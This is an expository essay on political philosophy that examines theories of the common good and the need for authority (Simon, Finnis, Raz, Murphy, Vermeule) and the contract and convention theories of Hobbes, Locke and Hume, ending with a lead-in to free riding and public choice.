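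The aggregative conception also faces a difficulty, which the French Catholic philosopher Yves Simon illustrated with an example. A moneylender finances a craftsman's workshop, hoping for a return of 10 per cent, while the craftsman hopes for 20. They talk warmly of their common interest, but the 30 per cent is only the sum of two private goods. In *Philosophy of Democratic Government*, Simon (1951) holds that a good is common only if it is of a kind that leads those who pursue it to share a life of desire and action. A defender of Murphy can reply that friendship and fair dealing are among the goods of individuals, so a whole town of flourishing people would share much more than the two partners do.

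This reply leads to Murphy's charge that the distinctive conception is redundant. If living in a just town is good for its residents, the aggregate already includes that good, and if it is good for none of them, it is hard to see why anyone should care about it.

Duke replies with an account taken from Aristotle, who identified the common advantage with justice. On this account, citizens share directly in the good of the community, so it is not the good of some larger being above them. The community is prior to the individual in that its good is more valuable, so it may ask a homesteader to risk his farm. The account allows for a limit on such demands: a community might justly require someone to give up income or health, but not moral integrity. In *Political Authority and the Common Good*, Duke sees it as a strength of the common good that it reconciles two seemingly conflicting features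 of authority, which exists for the good of individuals and yet can subordinate one person's good to the community's.

On Murphy's aggregate view, the homesteader should also go to the more important position if more farms would survive, so sacrifice alone does not separate the two philosophers. A string quartet shows their difference better. Playing well together is good for each of the four players, but it can't be divided among them, and nobody can describe what the violist enjoys without mentioning the other three. Duke would call this one good that four people share, while Murphy can count it as a good in each of four lives. Both descriptions will nearly always support the same actions. Murphy's charge is therefore strong if a conception of the common good has to supply new reasons for action, and weaker if it only has to describe correctly what people value.

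### Why sensible and virtuous people would need authority

Simon's main purpose was to refute what he called the deficiency theory of government, which Thomas Paine had summed up as "Society is produced by our wants and government by our wickedness." To test it, Simon imagined a society whose members were all intelligent and good. Some kinds of authority would be little needed there. Parents, for example, govern children because children cannot yet govern themselves, and good parents work to make their authority unnecessary. Simon wanted to know whether adults without such deficiencies would still need any authority.

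Simon begins with a married couple. Both are clever and well-intentioned, but one wants to spend the summer at the seaside and the other in the hills. To go together, they must either come to the same opinion or agree in advance to follow a single decision whatever each of them thinks. Simon calls the second arrangement authority, whether the decision comes from one person or from a majority.

Such people could not be relied on to agree about practical decisions. A scientific demonstration can in principle win everyone's assent, but practical decisions cannot be demonstrated in this way. Simon describes a father who decides, after careful thought, that a train journey will be good for his family. The train crashes and one of his children dies. The father still judged well, because his decision was what care and goodwill required, but he could never have proved beforehand that it was right.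 General moral rules only partly determine a particular decision. The rest depends on good character, and people cannot pass on its inclinations to others by argument.

In a 1940 booklet, Simon had concluded from this alone that even perfect people would need authority, since anyone could always object that a better plan might exist. The philosopher Jacques Maritain pointed out that if only one course of action will secure the common good, fully informed and perfectly virtuous people will all be drawn to it, with or without a proof. Simon accepted the criticism and called his earlier view a serious error. His new example is a nation that can save itself only by fighting a just war. Citizens who oppose the war must lack goodwill, intelligence or information, so an authority that overrides them is only making up for a defect.

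His revised argument therefore rests on cases in which more than one course of action would work, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on. A driver who prefers the left is neither wicked nor ignorant, so making people more virtuous or better informed would not get everyone to drive on the right. In such cases, a community that needs to act together would agree unanimously only by luck. Simon concludes that it needs authority because of what a society is, not because of anything wrong with its members.

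Some nineteenth-century anarchists thought that several plans look equally good only because people know too little about them, and that a developed social science would always reveal the best one. Simon responds by returning to the example of the summer holiday. A poor family has to stay at home. If the children are ill and need a change of air, the family can't stay at home, and if one of them also sleeps badly by the sea, only the hills are left. A rich and healthy family can choose any of the three. Money, health and strength widen the options, and Simon thinks that knowledge does too. It shows that some plans are illusions, but it also makes many more plans possible, so an enlightened society would have more decisions to make than an ignorant one.

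This is a convincing reply to the anarchists, but it proves less than the word "authority" suggests, because a couple who toss a coin and abide by the result have submitted to authority in Simon's sense, though nobody has given an order. Simon also says that agreement and authority are the only ways to secure united action. Like Aquinas, he overlooks convention, which can also secure it unless a choice is urgent or people care too much about the alternatives to let habit settle it.

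### Who looks after the whole

Simon thought a second argument more fundamental. He argued that even good people, who love the common good and will give up their own advantage for it, need authority to direct them towards it. He drew on Aquinas's example of a judge who rightly sentences a criminal to death while the man's wife, just as rightly, wants him to live. They differ because the judge is responsible for the community's good and the wife for her family's. Simon believed that the community itself is better off if wives want their husbands to survive, even when the husbands are murderers.

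Simon explains this by distinguishing two ways of willing the common good. Willing it formally means wanting it to prevail, whatever that requires, while willing it materially means wanting the particular thing it requires. An officer ordered to hold a position at all costs wills the common good formally because he wants his country to win the war. The high command is responsible for deciding whether victory depends on that position. If it stops answering, the officer has to defend the position and also work out whether defending it still makes sense. Simon remarks that only the strongest characters can bear both tasks.

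Simon thinks society would suffer if everybody attended to the whole all the time. He compares two Latin teachers. One would turn every child in the school into a Latin scholar if he could, even if their mathematics suffered. The other recommends Latin only as part of a balanced programme that also includes modern languages and enough sleep. Simon thinks the second teacher, though more reasonable, accomplishes little, while the first serves the community well as long as someone else draws up the timetable. He also argues that if people cared only for the whole, a man's wife and son would mean no more to him than any other woman or boy.

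Simon concludes that people should devote themselves to particular tasks and particular people, and that someone must therefore look after the whole. Those who care for the parts must obey those who care for the whole, so the wife may plead for her husband but has to give way to the court. This does not require a separate class of rulers. A group of pioneers may work on their own farms and meet every other day to decide matters that concern them all, acting as the public authority only during the meeting. The Latin teacher can likewise sit on the committee that draws up the timetable, though Simon admits that specialists find it hard to set their specialities aside.

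Unlike the choice between hills and seaside, the argument explains how people can be at odds over very important matters without any of them being at fault. Its weak point is the step from "someone must look after the whole" to "someone must give orders". Early liberals thought that a good overall result could come from many people minding their own affairs. Simon replies that they were tacitly relying on a hidden manager, whom they called nature, Providence or evolution, and that hard experience had since discredited the idea. His reply is a claim about how well markets and other undirected arrangements perform. It may be true of some and false of others, so the examples of wives and Latin teachers cannot establish it. People in charge of the whole can also make the zealot's mistake; a finance minister, for example, may come to believe that a balanced budget is the common good.

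### The farmer and the polluted river

A community may need binding decisions without each of its members having a duty to obey each of its laws. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz denied in *The Authority of Law* (1979) that there is any such duty, even in a good society with a just legal system. One of his examples was a river that will be clean if enough people refrain from polluting it. Raz agreed that everyone has a moral reason to do their part. He also agreed that law helps, because it sets penalties for people who would not otherwise contribute and makes public what the scheme is and what each person has to do.

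Raz nevertheless holds that a person's moral reasons come entirely from other people's cooperation. If the people upstream all cart their waste away, someone who dumps his in the water spoils what they have achieved. Whether they cooperate because of a statute, a campaign by enthusiasts or a habit that spread on its own "matters not at all to one's moral reasoning".

Finnis (1984), in *The Authority of Law in the Predicament of Contemporary Social Theory*, answers that Raz has assumed a consensus that does not exist. A farmer on the river bank may think that a national policy against pollution is a mistake because landowners will need compensation, industry will need other ways to dispose of its waste, and exporters are already struggling against foreign firms without such rules. A person with no land on the river could hold the same opinion out of concern for the economy. The farmer has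 no sufficient reason to agree when campaigners ask him to stop polluting. Even when his neighbours begin to stop voluntarily, he can regard their new practice as misguided, and joining them would cost him money.

Then the legislature passes a law against pollution. The farmer still thinks the policy is bad for the country and for him, but he now also considers what the legal system does for him. It protects his barns from arson, makes his customers pay what they promised, and taxes other people to support the price of his crops. He also thinks that voting is a fair way to settle national questions, and when his own side wins he expects the losers to comply. He could probably go on polluting in secret, but he decides to obey because he wants to deal fairly with his fellow citizens, as he wants them to deal fairly with him.

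Finnis argues that the campaign does not deserve the same loyalty as the law because it concerns only rivers, while the law forms a "seamless web" from which nobody may pick the rules he likes. The legal system that burdens the farmer over his waste also binds the people who might burn his barns or cheat him, and it will still bind others for his benefit when he is old and ill. The law also changes how he stands towards the campaigners. He could reasonably be fairly indifferent to their concerns without it, but under the law they too bear burdens that the community has imposed for the supposed good of all, including him.

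The disagreement would remain even if everyone had good intentions, because there are several reasonable things to do with a river, and Finnis describes four.

| Scheme | What people gain from it |
|---|---|
| Pure water | Beauty, swimming, fish, and drinking water that needs little treatment |
| Open sewer | The cheapest disposal of waste, and no cost of policing |
| Unlimited disposal for a fee | Easy disposal, with revenue to pay for other water supplies and health services |
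| Limited disposal under supervision | Some fish, some beauty and little infection, together with some disposal of waste |

Suppose that a quarter of the population favours and follows each scheme. The river becomes a sewer, because the other schemes bring no significant benefits when only a quarter of the people comply. Like Simon, Finnis sees only two ways to choose one scheme, unanimity or authority. The choice has to bind people who wanted something else, and keep binding them after the vote. He thinks legal systems have a special claim to make such choices because they can act quickly and clearly, by general rules, and can deal with free riders through procedures that leave little room for favouritism.

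Finnis refutes Raz's claim that the law makes no difference at all. After the vote the farmer has a reason he did not have before, whether or not his neighbours have changed their ways yet. But Finnis wants to show that everyone under a reasonably just legal system has some moral obligation to obey each of its laws, and he has chosen an example that favours his case. His farmer owns property, sells under contract and receives a subsidy. The farmer's labourer has no property that anyone would burn and no crops to sell. If obedience is a fair return for benefits, the labourer owes less of it. A farmer who thinks the elections are rigged would also lack one of the reasons that persuade Finnis's farmer.

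### Raz, Green and Murphy on the duty to obey

Duke sets out two of Raz's objections in *Finnis on the Authority of Law and the Common Good* (2013). The first is that not every application of a law makes a moral difference. The farmer might rinse one bucket into the river at night, when it will harm no fish and nobody will ever know. The second is that people can often solve coordination problems without a government, as when neighbours agree on who clears a shared lane. Duke thinks that Finnis invites these objections by treating the common good as a means. If the law matters only for its effects, a person may ask on each occasion whether his own obedience will have any.

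As a remedy, Duke suggests treating the common good as an integral part of each person's good, an idea he finds in some passages of Finnis's own work. At the end of the article on the river, Finnis writes that the farmer can regard the impartial maintenance of the legal order as itself a good. If so, the man with the bucket has failed in his relationship with his fellow citizens even though the river is no dirtier. Duke admits that this richer conception is more contentious. It also fits poorly with Finnis's later description of the political common good as chiefly instrumental. Finnis makes an exception there for courts that put wrongs right, but what the man does in secret never comes before a court.

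*Law, Co-ordination and the Common Good* (1983), by Leslie Green, another legal philosopher, had criticised the appeal to coordination. In the game theorists' kind of coordination problem, nobody gains by departing from a solution once everyone expects it, so a duty to comply is unnecessary. Finnis accepts this account of the game and infers that the game is a poor model of law. He uses "coordination problem" more broadly, for any situation in which many people would benefit from acting together and have enough shared interest to make some scheme attractive, even if some of them would prefer no scheme to the one chosen. He therefore calls Green's criticism irrelevant, though he concedes that he should have drawn the distinction more explicitly in his earlier work. But people who would prefer no scheme need a further reason to comply, and Finnis appeals to fairness to supply it, so the duty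 to comply rests on fairness rather than on coordination, as it had seemed to.

Duke also cites Green for a difficulty that faces any natural-law theory of obligation. If law binds because it serves human good, it is not obvious why people owe special obedience to the laws of their own country, when another country's laws may serve human good just as well. Finnis's farmer has a fairly good answer, because his own country's legal system protects his barns. The answer is less complete when a river crosses a border, because a downstream farmer's clean water may depend on a foreign statute.

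Murphy accepts that people have a duty to promote the common good but denies that this duty is enough to give the law authority over them. In *Natural Law in Jurisprudence and Politics* (2006) he argues that the duty does not specify each person's share. The law sets out one reasonable way to specify it, but there are others, and a person is not bound by the law's way merely because it is reasonable. He thinks it becomes binding on her if she accepts it as settling what she must do, which he treats as a form of consent.

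On Murphy's view, the householder who refuses to pay for the flood wall owes her neighbours something whatever she thinks of the council, but she owes the exact sum on the tax bill only if she has accepted the council's way of dividing the cost. Moschella, by contrast, does not make the council's authority depend on consent. Murphy's view better explains why one reasonable scheme binds a person when others were available. But it makes the law's authority weakest over the people for whom a community most needs it, those who would rather keep using a scheme of their own. Murphy can still criticise the householder for withholding her acceptance, but he cannot say that the council already had authority over her.

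### How far the state may go

Many defenders of the instrumental conception value it because they think it restrains governments. Robert P. George, replying to a critic in Public Discourse in 2013, argued that the common good of political society is fundamentally instrumental and that moral limits on government power follow from this. Finnis attributes a similar restraint to Aquinas. On his reading, human law aims at justice and peace among people, so it deals with outward acts that affect others. It may punish a soldier who runs away, because his cowardice endangers the people he has a duty to defend, but it should not require courage in general. The law may even stop short of full justice for the sake of peace. It can give a squatter good title to land after enough years, although a squatter who took the land in bad faith never becomes morally entitled to rely on that title.

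Finnis remarks that this position is hard to distinguish from the principle of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, that governments may restrain people only to prevent harm to others. In practice, his position permits governments to do much more. Finnis thinks that parents are responsible for their children's whole character and that governments may support them by upholding a public morality. He considers corrupting children an injustice, and his examples of corruption include greed and sloth as well as drugs. A government that applied this principle vigorously could regulate most advertising. Germain Grisez, whose political theory Finnis is defending, also read Aquinas differently. He thought that Aquinas did make the general promotion of virtue the main part of the political common good, and that Aquinas was wrong to do so.

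Calling the common good instrumental does not by itself limit what a government may do, because an instrument may be useful for many things. The argument also needs the premise that other people have the right to do certain work themselves. EPPC's *The Promise and Peril of the Political Common Good* supplies such a premise, that people will not flourish if the state takes over the rightful authority of families, schools, businesses and churches. This is close to subsidiarity, the principle that a larger body should help smaller ones do their own work and not take it over. People who hold the distinctive conception can accept it too. Simon gives them a reason, since a government that absorbed every particular task would destroy the attachments that make a community worth governing. The two sides disagree more clearly about whether a government may try to make adults virtuous for their own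 sake. Finnis thinks it may encourage virtue only because justice and peace depend on it. Someone who thinks that a good community consists partly in its citizens' good character has less reason to accept that limit.

Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, brought these disputes into American constitutional law with *Common Good Constitutionalism* (2022). He argues that judges and officials should read the constitution in light of an older legal tradition, in which law is a reasoned ordering of the community towards its common good. He understands this good as unitary, not as a sum of individual goods, which puts him nearer to Duke than to Murphy or Finnis. He therefore rejects originalism, the doctrine that judges must keep to the meaning a text had when it was adopted. He would also allow governments wide powers to protect health, safety and economic security. William Baude and Stephen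 Sachs, in a review published in 2023, objected that a theory of what law ought to achieve does not establish what current US law is.

Simon's and Finnis's arguments can strengthen that objection. If good people need authority to choose among several reasonable schemes, then a constitution is one such choice, and it works only if officials treat it as settled. A judge who sets aside its terms because another arrangement would better serve the common good acts like the farmer who ignores the pollution law because he prefers a different policy. Vermeule's best reply is that many constitutional phrases, such as "the general welfare", are too broad to have settled much, so a judge needs some view of their purpose before applying them. This is persuasive for such phrases, but it does not apply to a clause that fixes a president's term at four years, and it does not explain why a judge's view of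 the general welfare should prevail over an elected legislature's.

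## The case that government is a human construction: Hobbes, Locke and Hume

Aristotle and Aquinas argued that government is natural because humans need it. Other philosophers have started from the same need but concluded that people invented government to meet it, and that it has authority only because people agreed to it or have an interest in keeping it. Thomas Hobbes gave this view its most famous form during the English civil wars of the 1640s. John Locke and David Hume later defended versions that depend much less on fear and selfishness.

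### Ancient agreements

In Book II of the *Republic*, Plato's brother Glaucon sets out a popular account of justice so that Socrates can refute it. On this account, the best thing for a person is to wrong others and get away with it, and the worst is to suffer wrong without being able to retaliate. Most people are too weak to wrong others and get away with it, so they agree to give up doing wrong in return for protection from suffering it, and they call whatever the agreement requires just. Glaucon then tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen and kill the king. On the popular account, anyone with the ring would do the same.

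According to Aristotle, the sophist Lycophron held that law is a guarantee of people's just claims against one another. Aristotle objected that such a law does not make citizens good, and that a city with no other purpose would be only an alliance. Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, described justice as a pledge neither to harm nor to be harmed. He inferred that there is no justice or injustice towards animals, which cannot make pledges, and that a law stops being just when it stops being useful. His Roman follower Lucretius thought that the first humans lived much like solitary animals. Hoekstra (2007), in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*, cites Lucretius's view that humans would have died out without learning to make compacts of mutual advantage.

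These theories explain why people have justice and laws, but they do little to explain why anyone should obey a ruler. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), Hume wrote that he knew of only one ancient passage that based the duty to obey government on a promise. It is in Plato's *Crito*, where Socrates refuses to escape from prison because he has tacitly promised to obey the laws.

### Whether friendship can hold a city together

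Hobbes, in *De Cive* (1642), denies that human beings are born fit for society. He argues that if people loved one another simply as human beings, they would love everybody equally, but they seek out those who bring them honour or profit. His evidence is how people behave when they meet. Traders attend to their business, and colleagues in public office form a "market-friendship" with more jealousy in it than love. Those who meet for amusement laugh at one another's faults and criticise whoever is absent, and philosophers all want to be the master.

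Hobbes concludes that people enter society for gain or for glory. Glory cannot support a lasting society, because if everyone has it, no one does. Gain cannot support one either, because a person with nothing to fear would get more by ruling others than by cooperating with them. Large and lasting societies must therefore have begun in mutual fear. Hobbes uses "fear" to mean the foresight of future harm, which leads people to lock their doors at night and carry swords when they travel.

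The opening step is weak because favouritism does not prove that general goodwill is absent. Someone can care a little about every human being and much more about her friends. Critics also complained that people plainly live together. Hobbes granted in a note that infants need help and adults want company, but he argued that a civil society is more than a meeting. It is a bond whose members must make promises, and a baby does not know what a promise is. He concluded that people become fit for society by education, not by nature.

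An Aristotelian will reply that no one thought infants were ready for citizenship. Gooding and Hoekstra (2020), in *Hobbes and Aristotle on the Foundation of Political Science*, grant that Hobbes ignores the subtleties of Aristotle's view, but they think his note raises a real difficulty. If "political by nature" means only that people can learn to live politically, it explains very little. And if the true human end appears only in people who have had the right education, we must already know how people ought to live to say which education is right. Gooding and Hoekstra allow that Aristotle might accept this circularity, because he was addressing students who had already been brought up well.

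They also argue that Hobbes and Aristotle both thought people make the commonwealth and need it, contrary to the usual account, on which Hobbes claimed and Aristotle denied that people make it for their own purposes. Aristotle held that friendship keeps cities together, by which he meant a mutually useful relationship among citizens who share an understanding of what equality requires. He also described law as a kind of agreement. Hobbes thought such agreements oblige nobody until a sovereign can enforce them. On this reading, Aristotle would expect householders who agree about fairness to pay for most of the flood wall willingly, while Hobbes would expect each of them to wait and see whether a collector comes.

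Hobbes thought people could sometimes form groups without a sovereign. Saralegui (2025), in *Hobbes y la sociabilidad natural*, finds several natural societies in Hobbes's works, including families, coalitions against whoever is strongest, and bands that fight together for a time. Hobbes thought none of them could secure a reliable peace.

### How moderate people come to fight

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that people are roughly equal in strength and wit. Even the strongest man is vulnerable to the weakest, so no natural ranking settles who must give way. Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want. When two of them want the same field and neither recognises the other's claim, they become enemies. Hobbes calls this cause of quarrel competition.

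Suppose a farmer wants only his own field. He still cannot avoid conflict, because a well-kept field attracts people who would like to take it. He fears that his neighbour may attack him and knows that the neighbour fears the same of him, so each has a reason to strike first. Hobbes calls this distrust "diffidence". Others fight for glory, over slights such as being laughed at. The result is a war of all against all, by which Hobbes means a general readiness to fight with nobody to prevent it. Few people will plant or build if they cannot count on keeping the results, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

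Hoekstra points out that any one of the three causes is enough to start the conflict, and that it starts sooner when people's motives are mixed, because timid people have more to fear when some of their neighbours are greedy or proud. Hobbes's argument therefore does not require everyone to be vicious. He meant his premises to be true of people generally. Distrust can bring even two moderate farmers into conflict if neither can tell that the other is moderate.

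Hobbes offered peoples in America, civil wars and the armed frontiers of kings as real examples of this condition. The American example is poor evidence, because his list of what these peoples lacked repeats an exaggeration common in European writing after Columbus. But Hobbes thought people return to the natural condition whenever their government collapses, so he did not equate it with the distant past. Hoekstra thinks Hobbes's main purpose was to frighten citizens into keeping the government they had.

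Many readers treat Hobbes's argument as a prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking is the safer choice for each person until a sovereign punishes attackers. Hoekstra considers the objection that people who meet repeatedly could learn to cooperate without a sovereign by beginning peacefully and then copying what the other did last time. He replies that this works only if little is at stake in early encounters, because someone who trusts the wrong armed stranger may be killed. The reply is convincing for armed strangers, but not for villagers who have known one another for years and risk only small losses, such as a spade they have lent.

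### Bees, ants and the covenant

In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes asks what would end the war. He argues that an alliance of a few families is too small, because a slightly larger force can defeat it, and that a crowd that unites for one battle falls apart when the enemy has gone. He also argues that people won't keep the peace simply because they see that it is reasonable. If a great multitude could do that, all mankind could, and nobody would need government. Bees and ants live together without a ruler to frighten them, but Hobbes gives six reasons why people cannot.

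| Bees and ants | Human beings |
|---|---|
| Do not compete for honour | Compete for it, and so come to envy, hatred and war |
| Serve the common good by following their private good | Enjoy only what sets them above others |
| See no fault in how their common business is run | Often think they could govern better, and pull in different directions |
| Use their voices only to make known desires and feelings | Can use words to make good look evil and evil look good |
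| Take no offence while they are comfortable | Resent wrongs as well as losses, and are most troublesome when comfortable |
| Agree by nature | Agree only by covenant, which is artificial |

Aristotle had used speech and the sense of justice to show that human beings are more political than bees. Gooding and Hoekstra observe that Hobbes presented the same capacities as causes of discord, but they add that the difference is partly one of emphasis. Aristotle warned that people can use their intelligence as a weapon, and Hobbes thought that only creatures with reason and language could make covenants. This weakens the comparison as an argument for a sovereign, because an orator can use speech to talk a crowd out of rebellion as well as into it. The last contrast, between natural and artificial agreement, is also closer to Hobbes's conclusion than to evidence for it.

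Hobbes's remedy is a covenant of every man with every man. Each in effect agrees to give up his right of governing himself to a particular man or assembly, on condition that the others do the same. The ruler receives the use of their combined strength. Hobbes insists that this is more than agreement because it turns a multitude into one person. He calls that person a "mortal god" and, in the book's introduction, an "artificial man". Each subject counts as the author of whatever the sovereign does for the common peace and safety. If the council with the flood wall were a Hobbesian sovereign, the householder who refuses to pay the tax would count as its author.

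Hobbes also allows people to acquire a sovereign by conquest. If a conqueror spares his enemies' lives on condition that they submit, Hobbes holds that he has as much right to rule them as a ruler they had chosen. This makes the theory fit many actual governments, but it also makes agreement mean very little. Few people would say that someone who submits with a sword at his throat has authorised his conqueror, even though he has made a choice.

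### Locke's natural law without natural rulers

In John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), people create government by consent, but natural law already binds them in the state of nature, before any legislature exists. They can learn through reason that this law forbids harming another in life, health, liberty or possessions. They also own what they have mixed their labour with. Ernest Barker, in his introduction to the collection *Social Contract*, contrasts this right of property, which exists before the community, with Hobbes's view that government creates property and may therefore control it.

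Trouble arises because everyone has a right to enforce the natural law and people judge badly in their own cases. A shepherd who has lost a lamb may in good faith punish the wrong neighbour, whose brothers then feel bound to avenge him. People need a settled law, an impartial judge and a power strong enough to carry out the sentence, so they agree to form a community, accept the decisions of its majority, and entrust a government with powers that each of them used to hold. If the government betrays that trust, they may resist it.

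None of this requires egoism, since the shepherd and the brothers may all care about justice. Locke's position resembles Simon's view that good people need some way to reach a common decision, but Locke denies that this need gives anyone a right to decide for the rest. Suárez held that a political community's power over its members follows from what such a community is, whereas in Locke's theory a government has only the powers that individuals had and handed over. For Locke, government is therefore constructed, although the moral law that limits it is natural.

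Locke's theory depends heavily on consent. He held that a government may not tax people's property without their consent or that of their representatives, and he treated the majority's consent as everyone's. The refusing householder never voted for the council, so a Lockean must argue that she consented by being a member of the town. Locke thought that even someone merely travelling on a country's roads tacitly consents to its laws while there.

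### Hume's rowers

Hume argued that government is a human construction without assuming a war of all against all or a natural law that binds before convention. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of the *Treatise*, he complains that philosophers' descriptions of human selfishness are as far from nature as the monsters in fables. He holds that few people love any other single person as much as themselves, but that in most people the kind affections together outweigh the selfish ones. His evidence is that a man who controls his family's income usually spends most of it on his wife and children.

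This generosity also causes problems because it is confined to family and friends. A father who takes his neighbour's corn for his hungry children is not being selfish, but the neighbour still loses his corn. Hume adds that possessions are scarce and pass easily from one person to another. Nobody can steal another person's peace of mind, and a thief who injures a man's body gains nothing he can use. A society therefore needs a rule that leaves people in possession of what they have. If goods were as plentiful as air, or if people cared for strangers as they do for themselves, the rule would be pointless. In *Of Justice*, a section of his later *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume calls public utility the sole origin of justice.

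The rule can arise without a contract. Two men in a boat row together without promising anything, because each sees that rowing is in his interest if the other rows too. Similarly, I leave your goods alone because I expect you to leave mine alone. The practice grows slowly, as people learn what happens when they break it, and Hume thinks languages and money developed in the same way. He also thinks human beings never lived without some such rule, since parents need one to keep the peace among their children. He therefore calls the state of nature a philosophical fiction, useful only for studying what the passions would do without the understanding to direct them.

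Pomona College's course notes for *Political Philosophy Spring 2018* question Hume's comparison with rowing. If one man stops rowing, the boat stops and he loses along with his companion. But if I take your corn while you leave mine alone, I have both. Hume can ignore this case only if you will soon start taking my corn too, so my advantage cannot last. That is likely between neighbours but much less likely in a city, where a thief may never meet his victim again.

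Hume's account of government partly answers this difficulty. He argues in *Of the source of allegiance* that a small, poor society can last for some time without magistrates, though not without rules of property and promising. As people grow richer, immediate temptations overcome their more distant interest in public order, so they establish government to enforce the rules they already have, perhaps after learning the uses of command in war. Government is thus a second invention, added because the earlier invention of property and promising worked without it only on a small scale.

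### The passenger carried aboard asleep

Hume grants that consent must have played a part in the earliest governments, since no chief could subdue a multitude by himself. But he denies that this early consent explains why anyone owes obedience now. Almost every government on record, he argues, began in conquest or usurpation. Even the English Revolution of 1688, which Locke's admirers celebrated, changed only the succession to the crown, and a majority of a group of seven hundred decided it for nearly ten million people. This history is a bigger problem for Locke than for Hobbes, who counted submission to a conqueror as a covenant.

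A Lockean may answer that people consent tacitly by staying. Hume replies that a poor labourer who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no real choice about leaving. He says one might as well claim that a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he jumped off. Hume thinks the clearest tacit consent comes from a foreigner who settles in a country knowing its laws, yet governments rely less on that man's allegiance than on that of people born there. He also imagines a rebel who took up arms on the day he came of age. If allegiance depended on tacit consent, the rebel could plead that he had no time to give it, but no court accepts such a plea.

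Locke's defenders can say that he was explaining what makes a government rightful, so a history of conquest shows only that many governments have lacked a right to rule. Hume considers that conclusion absurd because nearly everyone believes in a duty of allegiance that does not come from a promise, and he treats general opinion as the final standard in morals. This is a poor argument, since general opinion has approved of slavery and Hume himself says that politicians encourage people to regard rebellion with horror. His argument about the ship is much better because it does not depend on what most people think. It leaves Locke to rely on either express consent, which hardly anyone has given, or tacit consent, which is not really consent.

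### Why keep the promise to obey?

Hume argues that even if every citizen had promised to obey the government, the promise would not be needed to explain why they should obey. People should keep their promises because they could not safely trade or work together otherwise. But they also could not live together in a large society without magistrates, and this gives them a reason to obey whether or not they have promised.

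Hume, in *Of the obligation of promises*, supports this by arguing that promising is a convention. In his example, your corn is ripe today and mine will be ripe tomorrow. We would both gain by helping each other, but I do not trust you to return the favour, so we work alone and both lose our harvests. People solve this problem by adopting a form of words on the understanding that anyone who uses it falsely will never be trusted again. Hume thinks an act of will could not create a duty without this convention, and he compares the supposed power of promises to transubstantiation. He adds that a wounded man who promises a surgeon a fee must pay it, while a man who promises money to a robber need not. Fear prompted both promises, so Hume explains the difference by the public interest in having surgeons paid.

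The objection applies most strongly to Hobbes. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, he defines injustice as breaking a covenant, but says that covenants of mutual trust are invalid while either side has reason to fear that the other will break them. Only a coercive power can remove this fear. But people have to make the founding covenant before any such power exists, so by Hobbes's own test it appears to be invalid. He might reply that the covenant and the power come into being together, because each person who submits immediately adds to the sovereign's strength. This reply works only if enough people submit at once, each confident that the others will. They would then already be coordinating without a sovereign, much as Hume's rowers do. Conquest avoids this problem because the conqueror already has coercive power, but in that case the covenant does not create it.

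Locke avoids this problem by placing the duty to keep promises in natural law, which binds people as human beings and not as members of a society. This concedes a lot to the natural-law side. If reason teaches people to keep promises before they have any government, a follower of Aquinas can ask why it does not also teach them to support institutions that their neighbours need. Locke answers that people are naturally free and equal, so no one is born under another adult's command. That rules out natural masters, but it less clearly rules out a natural duty to help pay for a flood wall.

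Hume avoids the circle because he derives both duties from the needs of society. He says people should obey because society could not otherwise survive, which is very nearly what Aquinas says. They disagree about what turns the need into a duty. Aquinas holds that people recognise through reason a good that everyone ought to pursue, while Hume traces moral obligation to the disapproval people feel when they see conduct that damages the public. On either view, the householder ought to pay her share even though she never agreed to anything.

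### The Foole

Hobbes knew that some people would accept his account of covenants and still ask why they should keep one when they would gain by breaking it. He gives this question to a character he calls the Foole. The Foole admits that covenants exist and that people call breaking them unjust, but he doubts that injustice is always unreasonable, particularly when it wins a man so much power that nobody can punish him. Hobbes gives him an example from English law, under which an heir to the crown who is condemned for treason has the condemnation voided when he inherits. A prince who murdered his father might therefore seem to have gained by it. Springborg (2010), in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*, notes that Hobbes was adapting a psalm about the fool who denies God, and that similar charges could be made against Hobbes himself. He had, after all, just said that nothing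 is unjust where there is no commonwealth.

Hobbes confines his reply to cases in which the other party has already performed or a power exists to make him perform. He argues that whether a decision is reasonable depends on what one could expect when making it, so a lucky result does not justify a reckless betrayal. He adds that nobody can survive in a condition of war without allies. A man who breaks his covenant, and so declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him, can remain in an alliance only if its members misjudge him, and he cannot sensibly stake his life on that. Rebellion is similarly unreasonable because it will probably fail, and if it succeeds it teaches others to rebel against the new ruler.

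This is a good answer to someone who announces his principles or openly betrays his allies. It fails against a careful cheat, because a man who breaks a covenant secretly declares nothing. Other people's mistakes are sometimes predictable too. A grain merchant may know that a certain customer never weighs the sacks. Suppose that giving short weight gains the merchant 10, and that he has a one in a hundred chance of being caught and losing 500. His expected loss is 5, so cheating pays. Hobbes needs the loss to be so terrible that no likely gain could outweigh it. In a war, where expulsion means death, it may be. In a peaceful country the merchant pays a fine and opens a shop in another town, so the reply is weakest where government has succeeded. A sovereign can raise the fine and employ more inspectors, but the inspectors have also promised to do their duty, and the merchant may bribe them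 to break that promise.

In the same chapter Hobbes describes a just man who thinks it beneath him to owe his comfort to fraud, out of "a certain nobleness or gallantness of courage, rarely found". Such a man would not cheat the customer even if he were sure to get away with it, but Hobbes thought there were too few like him to build a state on. Hume faced the same difficulty in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. His "sensible knave" generally follows the rules of honesty but profits from the exceptions. Hume admitted that if a man feels no revulsion at living this way, it is hard to find an argument that will satisfy him. A natural-law theorist can add that the knave does wrong even if nobody ever finds out, and that he misses the real good of dealing fairly with other people, but this will not stop a knave who cares nothing for that good.

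## Government as a device for self-interested individuals: free riding and public choice

Hume did not think that sensible knaves were the main reason large societies need government. In the *Treatise* he says that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each knows the other's mind and sees that the project will fail if he does not do his part. A thousand people, he argues, could not make such an agreement. They would find it hard to settle so complicated a plan and harder still to carry it out, because each would look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the others.

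Hume proposed giving the work to magistrates, who need to consult nobody else and who, he believed, have an immediate interest in the good of any large part of their subjects. In the twentieth century, economists explained in detail why a thousand people fail to cooperate on such work. Some of them, the founders of public choice theory, assumed that magistrates were self-interested too, and came to doubt Hume's view of them.

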